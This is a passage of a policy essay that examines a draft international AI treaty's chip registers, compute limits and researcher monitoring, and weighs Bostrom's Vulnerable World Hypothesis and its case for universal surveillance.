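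The technical body may presume approval for medical technology, but the draft doesn't say that the laboratory could then withhold the scans. The draft relies on officials being able to read the data, whereas schemes that re-run hashed samples of declared work are meant to spare inspectors from reading it.

### How officials would find small clusters

Governments would keep a register of every covered cluster and update it every 90 days. It would list each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Owners could not move chips without the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction.

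Large data centres would be easy to add to the register because satellites can see them. But 16 H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, and Scher and colleagues do not expect satellites or power monitoring to help find clusters of 100 chips or fewer. The search for these smaller clusters would depend more on watching people and their purchases. The researchers suggest compulsory reporting, sales records, payments to owners who hand over their chips, informants, surveillance of the black market and repair trade, and sting operations in which officials pretend to buy or sell chips.

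Finding small clusters would also take longer. The draft gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but its authors' timetable allows two years for those with 16 to 100 chips. To stop people from assembling new clusters out of loose chips, governments would also have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, which the commentary applies to sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A household computer with a typical graphics card is far below that level today, but an H100-equivalent is a fixed amount of computing power and consumer hardware keeps improving.

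### Who would see the information

The draft includes several privacy protections. Staff of the technical body could see training data only under supervision, their access would be logged, and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. The commentary says these rules should protect personal and health information, trade secrets and banking records. Inspectors who visit a suspected site could pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

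These protections would help against thieves and careless officials, but much less against the two leading governments. The technical body must give the United States and China all the information bearing on compliance that it receives or generates, and may not filter it. Each government would use the information in a verification programme built on its own intelligence services, and no article forbids either from using it for other purposes. In Iraq, the United States kept intelligence from the UN inspectors it was helping. Under this draft, the United States and China would receive the same files, but that would do little to protect anyone whose records are in them.

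The sharing rule also conflicts with whistleblower protection. One clause allows the technical body to reveal an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, but another requires it to withhold nothing from two governments, one of which may be the informant's own.

The technical body may adapt its checks to a facility's "sensitivity as relevant to national security", for example by admitting fewer foreign inspectors. A military data centre would qualify for lighter checks, but a newspaper's servers probably would not.

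Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and lists of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They also suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers and transparency. Their comparison may persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but to anyone who doesn't, the agreement would impose the monitoring without preventing anything worse.

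### Why a fixed limit would cover less each year

The draft treaty's limits are based on the algorithms of 2025. As Sastry and colleagues pointed out, better algorithms let smaller machines produce the same dangerous ability, so officials would have to keep lowering the limits or miss more and more of the runs that could produce it.

To see how fast this could happen, suppose that a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, and that a powerful gaming card can sustain 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. In a year the card performs

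10<sup>14</sup> × (3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

The run is about 32,000 times too large for it. If the computing required falls by a factor *g* each year, the card can do the job within a year after

*n* = log 32,000 / log *g* years.

The same formula applies to 16 H100s, the largest cluster that an owner does not have to declare. At the paper's assumed speed, these chips perform about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year, so the run is only 200 times larger than what they can do in a year.

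| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until 16 H100s could do the run in a year | Years until one gaming card could |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| 6× | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 16× | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 60× | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The gaming card catches up within ten years at a rate of 3×, six years at 6× and four years at 16×. The draft treaty's own threshold would fail much sooner, within five years even at the slowest rate.

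The draft provides a quick way to lower that threshold. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change the cluster size, the training limits or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The commentary mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit, which a single standard server would reach.

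### How fast the requirement is falling

Scher and colleagues use the 3× rate, which comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on the first stage of training, with data from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates, between about 3× and 4× a year. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

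Newer work points to faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that had taken different tests on a single scale. Its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The 6× in the table is a middle value for illustration. The two highest rates are from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. It estimates 16× to 60× by drawing a line through the models that achieved the most with the least training.

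That range may well be too high. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests, or trained them on data that contained the questions. Newer models also often do more computing when they answer, which can make up for less computing in training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that almost all the evidence points to the computing needed for training falling several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. But Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A gaming card could therefore start to matter in anywhere from a few years to well over a decade, if it could do the work at all.

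### Whether the gains would reach a home computer

Researchers measure efficiency mostly on models trained on many chips. A technique that saves 90 percent of the computing in a huge run may save much less in a small one, so the rates in the table may not apply to training on a single chip.

Memory is another obstacle. By a common rule of thumb, 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP is the right amount of training for a model with about 5 billion parameters. Training usually takes around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 80 gigabytes for a model of this size. That would fill an H100 and is more than three times what a 24-gigabyte gaming card holds. The owner could move some of the data to the computer's ordinary memory or store the numbers less precisely, but might lose speed or accuracy. The memory limit would therefore probably only delay a determined person. A more basic uncertainty is whether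 a model that small could have the dangerous ability, however well it was trained.

Epoch AI also suggests that most of the progress might come from better training data, not better algorithms. Anyone can copy good data to a small machine, but somebody has to produce it first, perhaps with the help of a larger model. If the agreement stopped the larger models, progress from better data might slow.

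The table leaves out other factors that make it too optimistic. Gaming cards will get faster, and at 3× a year, a card twice as fast would catch up about seven and a half months sooner. Owners can also link several cards or run them for longer than a year. Nor do they have to train a model from scratch, because developers have already released many capable models that people can download and modify. The draft would allow up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of such modification without monitoring, which would take the card in the example about three years.

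### Letting the agreement expire

A treaty could also keep its original scope and end before small machines became dangerous, giving governments time to prepare. At 3× a year, after five years the run in the example would need

10<sup>26</sup> / 3<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP,

or about ten months' work for 16 H100s. A five-year treaty could therefore do most of its job without ever lowering the limit. At 16× a year, the same run would need only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which a gaming card could perform in 11 days. Even a short treaty would then have to extend to people's homes or give up on preventing the run.

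Scher and colleagues give their agreement unlimited duration. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how long it will take to make very capable AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They would rather prepare for a long halt that governments can shorten. The parties would review the agreement every three years, and any of them could withdraw with a year's notice if it gave up its covered chips and chip-making equipment. However, the monitoring powers would continue until the United States and China agreed to end them.

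The time could go towards defences, such as securing power grids against cyberattacks. Sastry and colleagues recommended this approach for when small machines become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt it would be enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI systems able to attack may arrive before all the important targets are secure.

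When MIRI published its reasons for the training limits in November 2025, a commenter replied that 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, might be enough for superintelligence. Enforcing a limit that low would be very impractical, so the commenter argued for a plan that did not depend on one.

The two sides agree about monitoring consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do it, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to do so. The two sides disagree about what to do instead. Scher and colleagues' objections show that defence might fail, but their alternative could fail too.

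### Monitoring researchers instead of machines

The draft treaty's alternative is to stop the efficiency gains. If the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model stopped falling, the limit could stay where it was and home computers would remain below it. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

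Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in organisations they considered risky. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent misconduct.

How intrusive this would be depends on how many people it covered. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring even 70,000 people would affect far fewer than monitoring home computers. But it would intrude more on each of them, because an interviewer can ask what they are working on and with whom, while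 a chip register records what they own.

It would also be hard to keep the group of people being watched small. The paper acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI, and that intelligence services could easily miss it. A single idea can greatly reduce the computing power needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. If officials came to fear a secret discovery of that size, they would have a reason to watch many more people with the relevant skills. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, similar reasoning leads to surveillance of everyone.

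The paper's precedents are mixed. Under an American doctrine called "born secret", certain information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. American export rules held back private work on encryption until 1996 but did not stop it. Gentler measures seem to have worked better. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out certain dangerous genetic experiments. After the Cold War, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

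Limiting chips might slow research without monitoring researchers. In a discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argued that most clever algorithms would never have appeared without cheaper computing, because researchers find them through trial and error that takes a lot of computing. If so, efficiency would improve more slowly under an agreement that capped computing than the past rates in the table suggest. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since computing has become cheaper throughout the period that researchers have studied. Scher and colleagues would probably not rely on it, because they worry about new kinds of AI that need little computing.

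The draft would monitor machines as well as limit research, and inspectors would read the code of medium-sized training runs partly to look for signs of forbidden research. The monitoring might start before any binding limits on training. In the path to adoption that MIRI describes, the United States and China track chips and AI research at home before they negotiate those limits. If the negotiations failed, both governments would already have the tracking systems, with no agreement to restrict their use.

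## Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of universal surveillance

The MIRI draft would have officials monitor researchers, because one clever idea might make a dangerous model possible on ordinary hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more general version of that worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he asks what states would have to do if a discovery let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. He concludes that they would need the ability to watch everybody, all the time. He is writing about technology in general and mentions AI only occasionally, but a government that applied his reasoning to computers would have grounds for going far beyond a register of data-centre chips.

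### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and people could not un-invent one if they did.

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the imagined world, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction on 12 September 1933, could not explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government banned physics, the dismissed students would wonder why, and some would work it out. After a few cities had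 been destroyed, the police might confiscate glass and batteries, but they would never find them all. Bostrom expects such a society to end up with house raids, paid informants and constant digital monitoring, and he calls this the optimistic scenario.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

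- States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". Some might act out of hatred, delusion or a desire for revenge, and others just to see what would happen. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

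### From an invention to the surveillance of everyone

Bostrom's case for universal surveillance comes down to six premises.

1. Continued research will at some point put mass destruction within the reach of individuals or small groups.
2. A few of them will use it, whatever it costs them.
3. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and attempts to change people's motives will not stop them all, and no adequate defence will be ready in time.
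4. States can therefore prevent devastation only by watching everyone closely enough to interrupt an attack in preparation.
5. Every state has to do this, because an attacker in one unmonitored country can harm all the others.
6. The warning may be too short to build the system after the discovery, so states need to have it beforehand.

If all six are true, states have a reason to build the capacity for worldwide surveillance before they know what they will need it for. To illustrate the sixth, Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anyone could use it for mass killing.

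The fourth premise demands extraordinary reliability. Suppose that 8,000 people would each try to release a pathogen, and that one success would be enough to kill billions. For a 95 percent chance that nobody succeeds, the police could miss each attacker with a probability of only about

0.05 / 8,000 ≈ 6 × 10<sup>−6</sup>,

or one in 160,000. If each attack destroyed a single city instead, a system that stopped 99 percent of them would still let 80 through.

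### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates how such policing might work with a "high-tech panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police.

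People may remove the tag only in places that already have enough sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers what else the system could do.

Encryption would do little to protect privacy, because the authorities could see whatever people typed and everything on their screens. Confidential computing might hide a hospital's records from its cloud company, but the tag a doctor was wearing would film those records as the doctor read them.

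Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to around $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global GDP. That is a price at which the system would look affordable, and he does not claim that anyone could build it for that today. For eight billion people it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. Much depends on the screening. Suppose one H100 could follow 100 feeds at once. The world would need 80 million H100s, four times all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. At about $31,000 each, spread over five years, they would cost

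31,000 / (100 × 5) = $62 per person a year,

which leaves $78 for tags, networks, electricity and staff. If each chip could follow only 20 feeds, the chips alone would cost $310. Either way, states would have to build far more of the very machines that an AI agreement would limit.

If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have to review 800,000 innocent people. Bostrom also mentions a policy of jailing anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a greater than 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

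### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", though many people have read it as a proposal. The newspaper's story, published in April 2019, days after he presented the idea at the TED conference in Vancouver, was headlined *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (Cherwell, 2019). Bostrom said the article observes that a general ability to survive a black ball would require very effective policing, supported by mass surveillance, and better ways of settling the worst disputes between states. He added that both carried "huge downsides".

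Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers it as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. For example, despots could use the surveillance system to protect themselves from rebellion, and people who felt permanently on the record might stop saying anything unconventional.

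Bostrom's argument also supports only the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. The same cameras would show tax evaders and dissidents, but his argument does not justify catching them.

Still, the word "exactly" in his remark to Cherwell is an important qualifier. In the article's opening summary for policymakers, Bostrom states flatly that general protection against such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He later considers a pathogen that could kill billions if used maliciously even once. In that situation, he would consider a state that refused to monitor its citizens a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused because its constitution protected their privacy. A reader who thinks the hypothesis is probably true, and who gives little weight to drawbacks that Bostrom mostly leaves aside,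 will find something close to a recommendation in the article.

Bostrom suggests starting with smaller measures. States could track important laboratory equipment, screen the people who work with dangerous organisms, and tighten know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers. These measures resemble chip registers and identity checks on cloud customers. Bostrom warns that his proposed measures would cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

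### A system held in reserve

Because warning of a threat might be short, Bostrom suggests building the surveillance system early and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would make oppression more likely. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when less scrupulous people took office. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because building the system creates a risk of oppression even if the builders never intend to use it that way.

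Some verification designs, such as chips that accept new rules or archives that keep chatbot conversations for inspectors, would create a similar capacity on a smaller scale.

The length of time that such a capacity exists may matter more than the intentions of the people who create it. Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance that someone willing to abuse the system gains control of it. The chance that this happens at least once is

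1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 10 percent over five years, and

1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup> ≈ 45 percent over thirty.

Nobody knows the true yearly figure, but the calculation shows why an expiry date is worth having. Hardware in AI chips has a modest advantage because owners replace the chips as better ones appear, so the capacity would fade if manufacturers stopped including it. Databases and legal powers can last much longer.

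Bostrom's counterargument is that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the danger of totalitarianism by forestalling a cruder one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. This has some force for AI because secure enclosures for chips would take years to develop, so a government that demanded monitoring the week after a disaster would have to rely on raids, billing records and whatever telemetry suppliers already held. But the argument works only if the narrow system satisfies the frightened government. It might equally give that government a head start on broader surveillance. Nvidia went from offering voluntary monitoring to requiring it of foreign customers within a year, without a disaster prompting the change. Bostrom also notes that even a well-run system could inspire imitations without the same democratic safeguards.

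### Doubts that a black ball exists

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of the article, the economist Robin Hanson challenges the first premise. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, as many people in technology say. He cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on a theoretical index of lethality and found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

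This is good evidence against a steady rise, at least up to 2018, but weak evidence against a sudden jump. In 1933, nobody could have predicted what an atomic bomb would do from the record of conventional explosives. The physicist Michael Nielsen illustrates the problem with an imaginary planet in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sand consists of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would find the idea absurd. But burning magnesium is hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so once a chemist made a little oxygen and an intense spark, the sand could catch fire and the flames could spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and the example shows only that a vulnerable world is conceivable. He calls the rival view,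 that such inventions are extremely unlikely, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", and complains that many technologists assume it without argument.

Hanson's other objection is to reasoning from extreme scenarios, which he fears makes bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every improbable disaster that calls for more government, there may be an improbable disaster that more government would cause, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. He wants scholars to look for unfamiliar drawbacks as hard as they look for unfamiliar benefits. Bostrom says almost nothing about drawbacks because he thinks people already know them well. Hanson's position is stronger, because people know only the drawbacks of the surveillance they have lived under, and nobody has lived under a worldwide system with no country outside it to flee to.

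### Alternatives to watching everyone

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies before they are invented, showing which inventions lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. He argues that a good car mechanic knows which parts tend to fail and so doesn't have to monitor thousands of them. With a similar map, governments could restrict a few dangerous lines of research and leave everybody else alone. If the third premise is false in this way, the fourth no longer follows.

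But a mechanic has seen many broken cars, while nobody has experience of inventions that end civilisations. An accurate map would also guide attackers, so the mapmakers would face Szilard's dilemma. Ćirković concedes that the task is very complex, but thinks sceptics should have to prove it impossible. Even a rough map would help with AI. If researchers established that creating a certain dangerous ability always requires a giant cluster, inspectors looking for that ability could ignore small clusters.

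Faster progress might also make the third premise false by producing the defence before the attack. Cheap vaccines and better masks could make an engineered virus survivable, and Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. If an urn holds one black ball and one white ball that neutralises it, someone who draws them one at a time has a 50 percent chance of drawing the black one first, while someone who draws both together is safe. However, an attacker may need to succeed only once, and a newly discovered vaccine would still have to be delivered to eight billion people.

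Ćirković's other suggestion is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing the totalitarian ideas and regimes that, in his view, help to create it. Bostrom had already estimated that even halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The reason is that nobody knows how many attackers it would take. Suppose the number could lie anywhere from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Halving the residual covers log<sub>10</sub> 2 ≈ 0.3 of a step, so the chance of devastation falls by

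0.3 / 6 = 5 percentage points.

With only three steps of uncertainty, it falls by 10. Ćirković replies that even a partial reduction would provide more time. That is true, but most of the danger would remain.

### Whether surveillance would add to the threat

Ćirković claims that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysics student, watches Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Years later she receives a message from another planet and invites its inhabitants to invade the Earth. Ćirković also warns of a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance creates a creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so enlarges the group that surveillance was supposed to stop.

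A novel is weak evidence for the effect, and even in this one, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, a sect that Bostrom mentions as having sought weapons of mass destruction, arose in democratic Japan. Surveillance would also have to radicalise an enormous number of people for the vicious circle to cancel out a system that worked. If surveillance doubled the number of attackers from 8,000 to 16,000 but stopped 99 percent of them, 160 would get through, compared with 8,000 without surveillance. The number of attackers would have to increase a hundredfold for 8,000 to get through. The vicious circle is a more serious problem for a system that angers many people and catches few.

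The surveillance itself could be the catastrophe. Bostrom counts the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, and he made a similar point about permanent lock-in to UnHerd. He acknowledges that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, its rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A forum post, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, rejects worldwide real-time surveillance partly for this reason, and partly because democratic control on that scale seems so hard to achieve. The difficulty of democratic control also bears on the fifth premise, because a system that leaves out dictatorships does not protect anyone from attackers who live in them, but including them would give every dictator the cameras.

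### Whether design could limit it

Nielsen dislikes the panopticon but thinks people have too quickly dismissed the question of whether anyone could design surveillance that suppresses catastrophic risks and still leaves people at least as free as they are now. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where they apply. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI, which he thinks protects the world only if well-meaning people build the AI.

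Nielsen is encouraged by how little care has gone into existing systems. Most have weak outside oversight, no competition and no division of work among bodies with different motives, so there should be obvious improvements. He is also surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, considering how much they know. That impression deserves some caution, because companies cannot imprison their customers but governments can, and the SWIFT subpoenas showed how quietly a government may obtain a company's records. Nielsen does not claim to have solved the research problem he poses.

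Bostrom sketches an approach called "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for the decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a system that does its official job well and resists other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed.

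Structured transparency should be much easier to apply to chips than to people. A yes or no is enough to show whether a training run exceeded a numerical limit. Dividing update keys among rival states and using zero-knowledge proofs are both forms of structured transparency. But whether a man in a kitchen is making soap or a bomb depends on what he bought, whom he has been talking to and what he intends. To determine this, a system has to collect nearly everything, and structured transparency can limit only what the system passes on.

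### When the argument reaches ordinary computers

A register of AI chips would track perhaps 20 million machines, while Bostrom's panopticon would track eight billion people. The difference in how much data officials would receive from each chip or person is even larger. At one megabit per second, a modest rate for video, each person's tag would send about 11 gigabytes a day, while a chip that answered an hourly ping with a 100-byte message would send 2.4 kilobytes.

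Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance does not automatically apply to verifying AI agreements, because it concerns destructive individuals. He puts a race to build superintelligence in a separate category, in which competition tempts powerful actors to take risks that endanger everyone. He doubts that watching citizens would do much to prevent such races. It might make arms agreements easier to verify, but it could just as well worsen conflict between states, as better tools for taxation, conscription and propaganda did in the past. His remedy is global governance with inspections as intrusive as the danger requires, which for AI suggests inspecting large data centres.

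Bostrom also calls restricting access to materials a great way to deal with some threats, but says it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. Today's advanced AI chips are more like enriched uranium than glass in how hard they are to obtain. How much surveillance a government would have reason to conduct therefore depends on the threat it wants to prevent.

| The danger | What states would have reason to watch |
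|---|---|
| A race to train giant models | Large data centres |
| A dangerous model that needs at least a small cluster | Chip sales and small clusters |
| A model that works on a home computer, but whose user then needs rare materials, such as made-to-order DNA | Sellers of those materials |
| A model that works on a home computer, but whose attacks defenders can contain | Mainly the likely targets |
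| A model that works on a home computer and lets its user cause devastation directly | Every computer, or every user |

Only the last case extends the argument to all computers. Falling training costs could bring it about, and so could a leak, because a model trained on a giant cluster may run on much smaller machines once someone has published or stolen it. Supporters of chip monitoring can fairly argue that tightly controlling a few large clusters now could prevent that case.

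If it did arise, monitoring hardware would be a poor response, because an attacker could use an older computer. A government that accepted all six premises would have to watch the person using the computer, and would want something like Bostrom's tag to do so.
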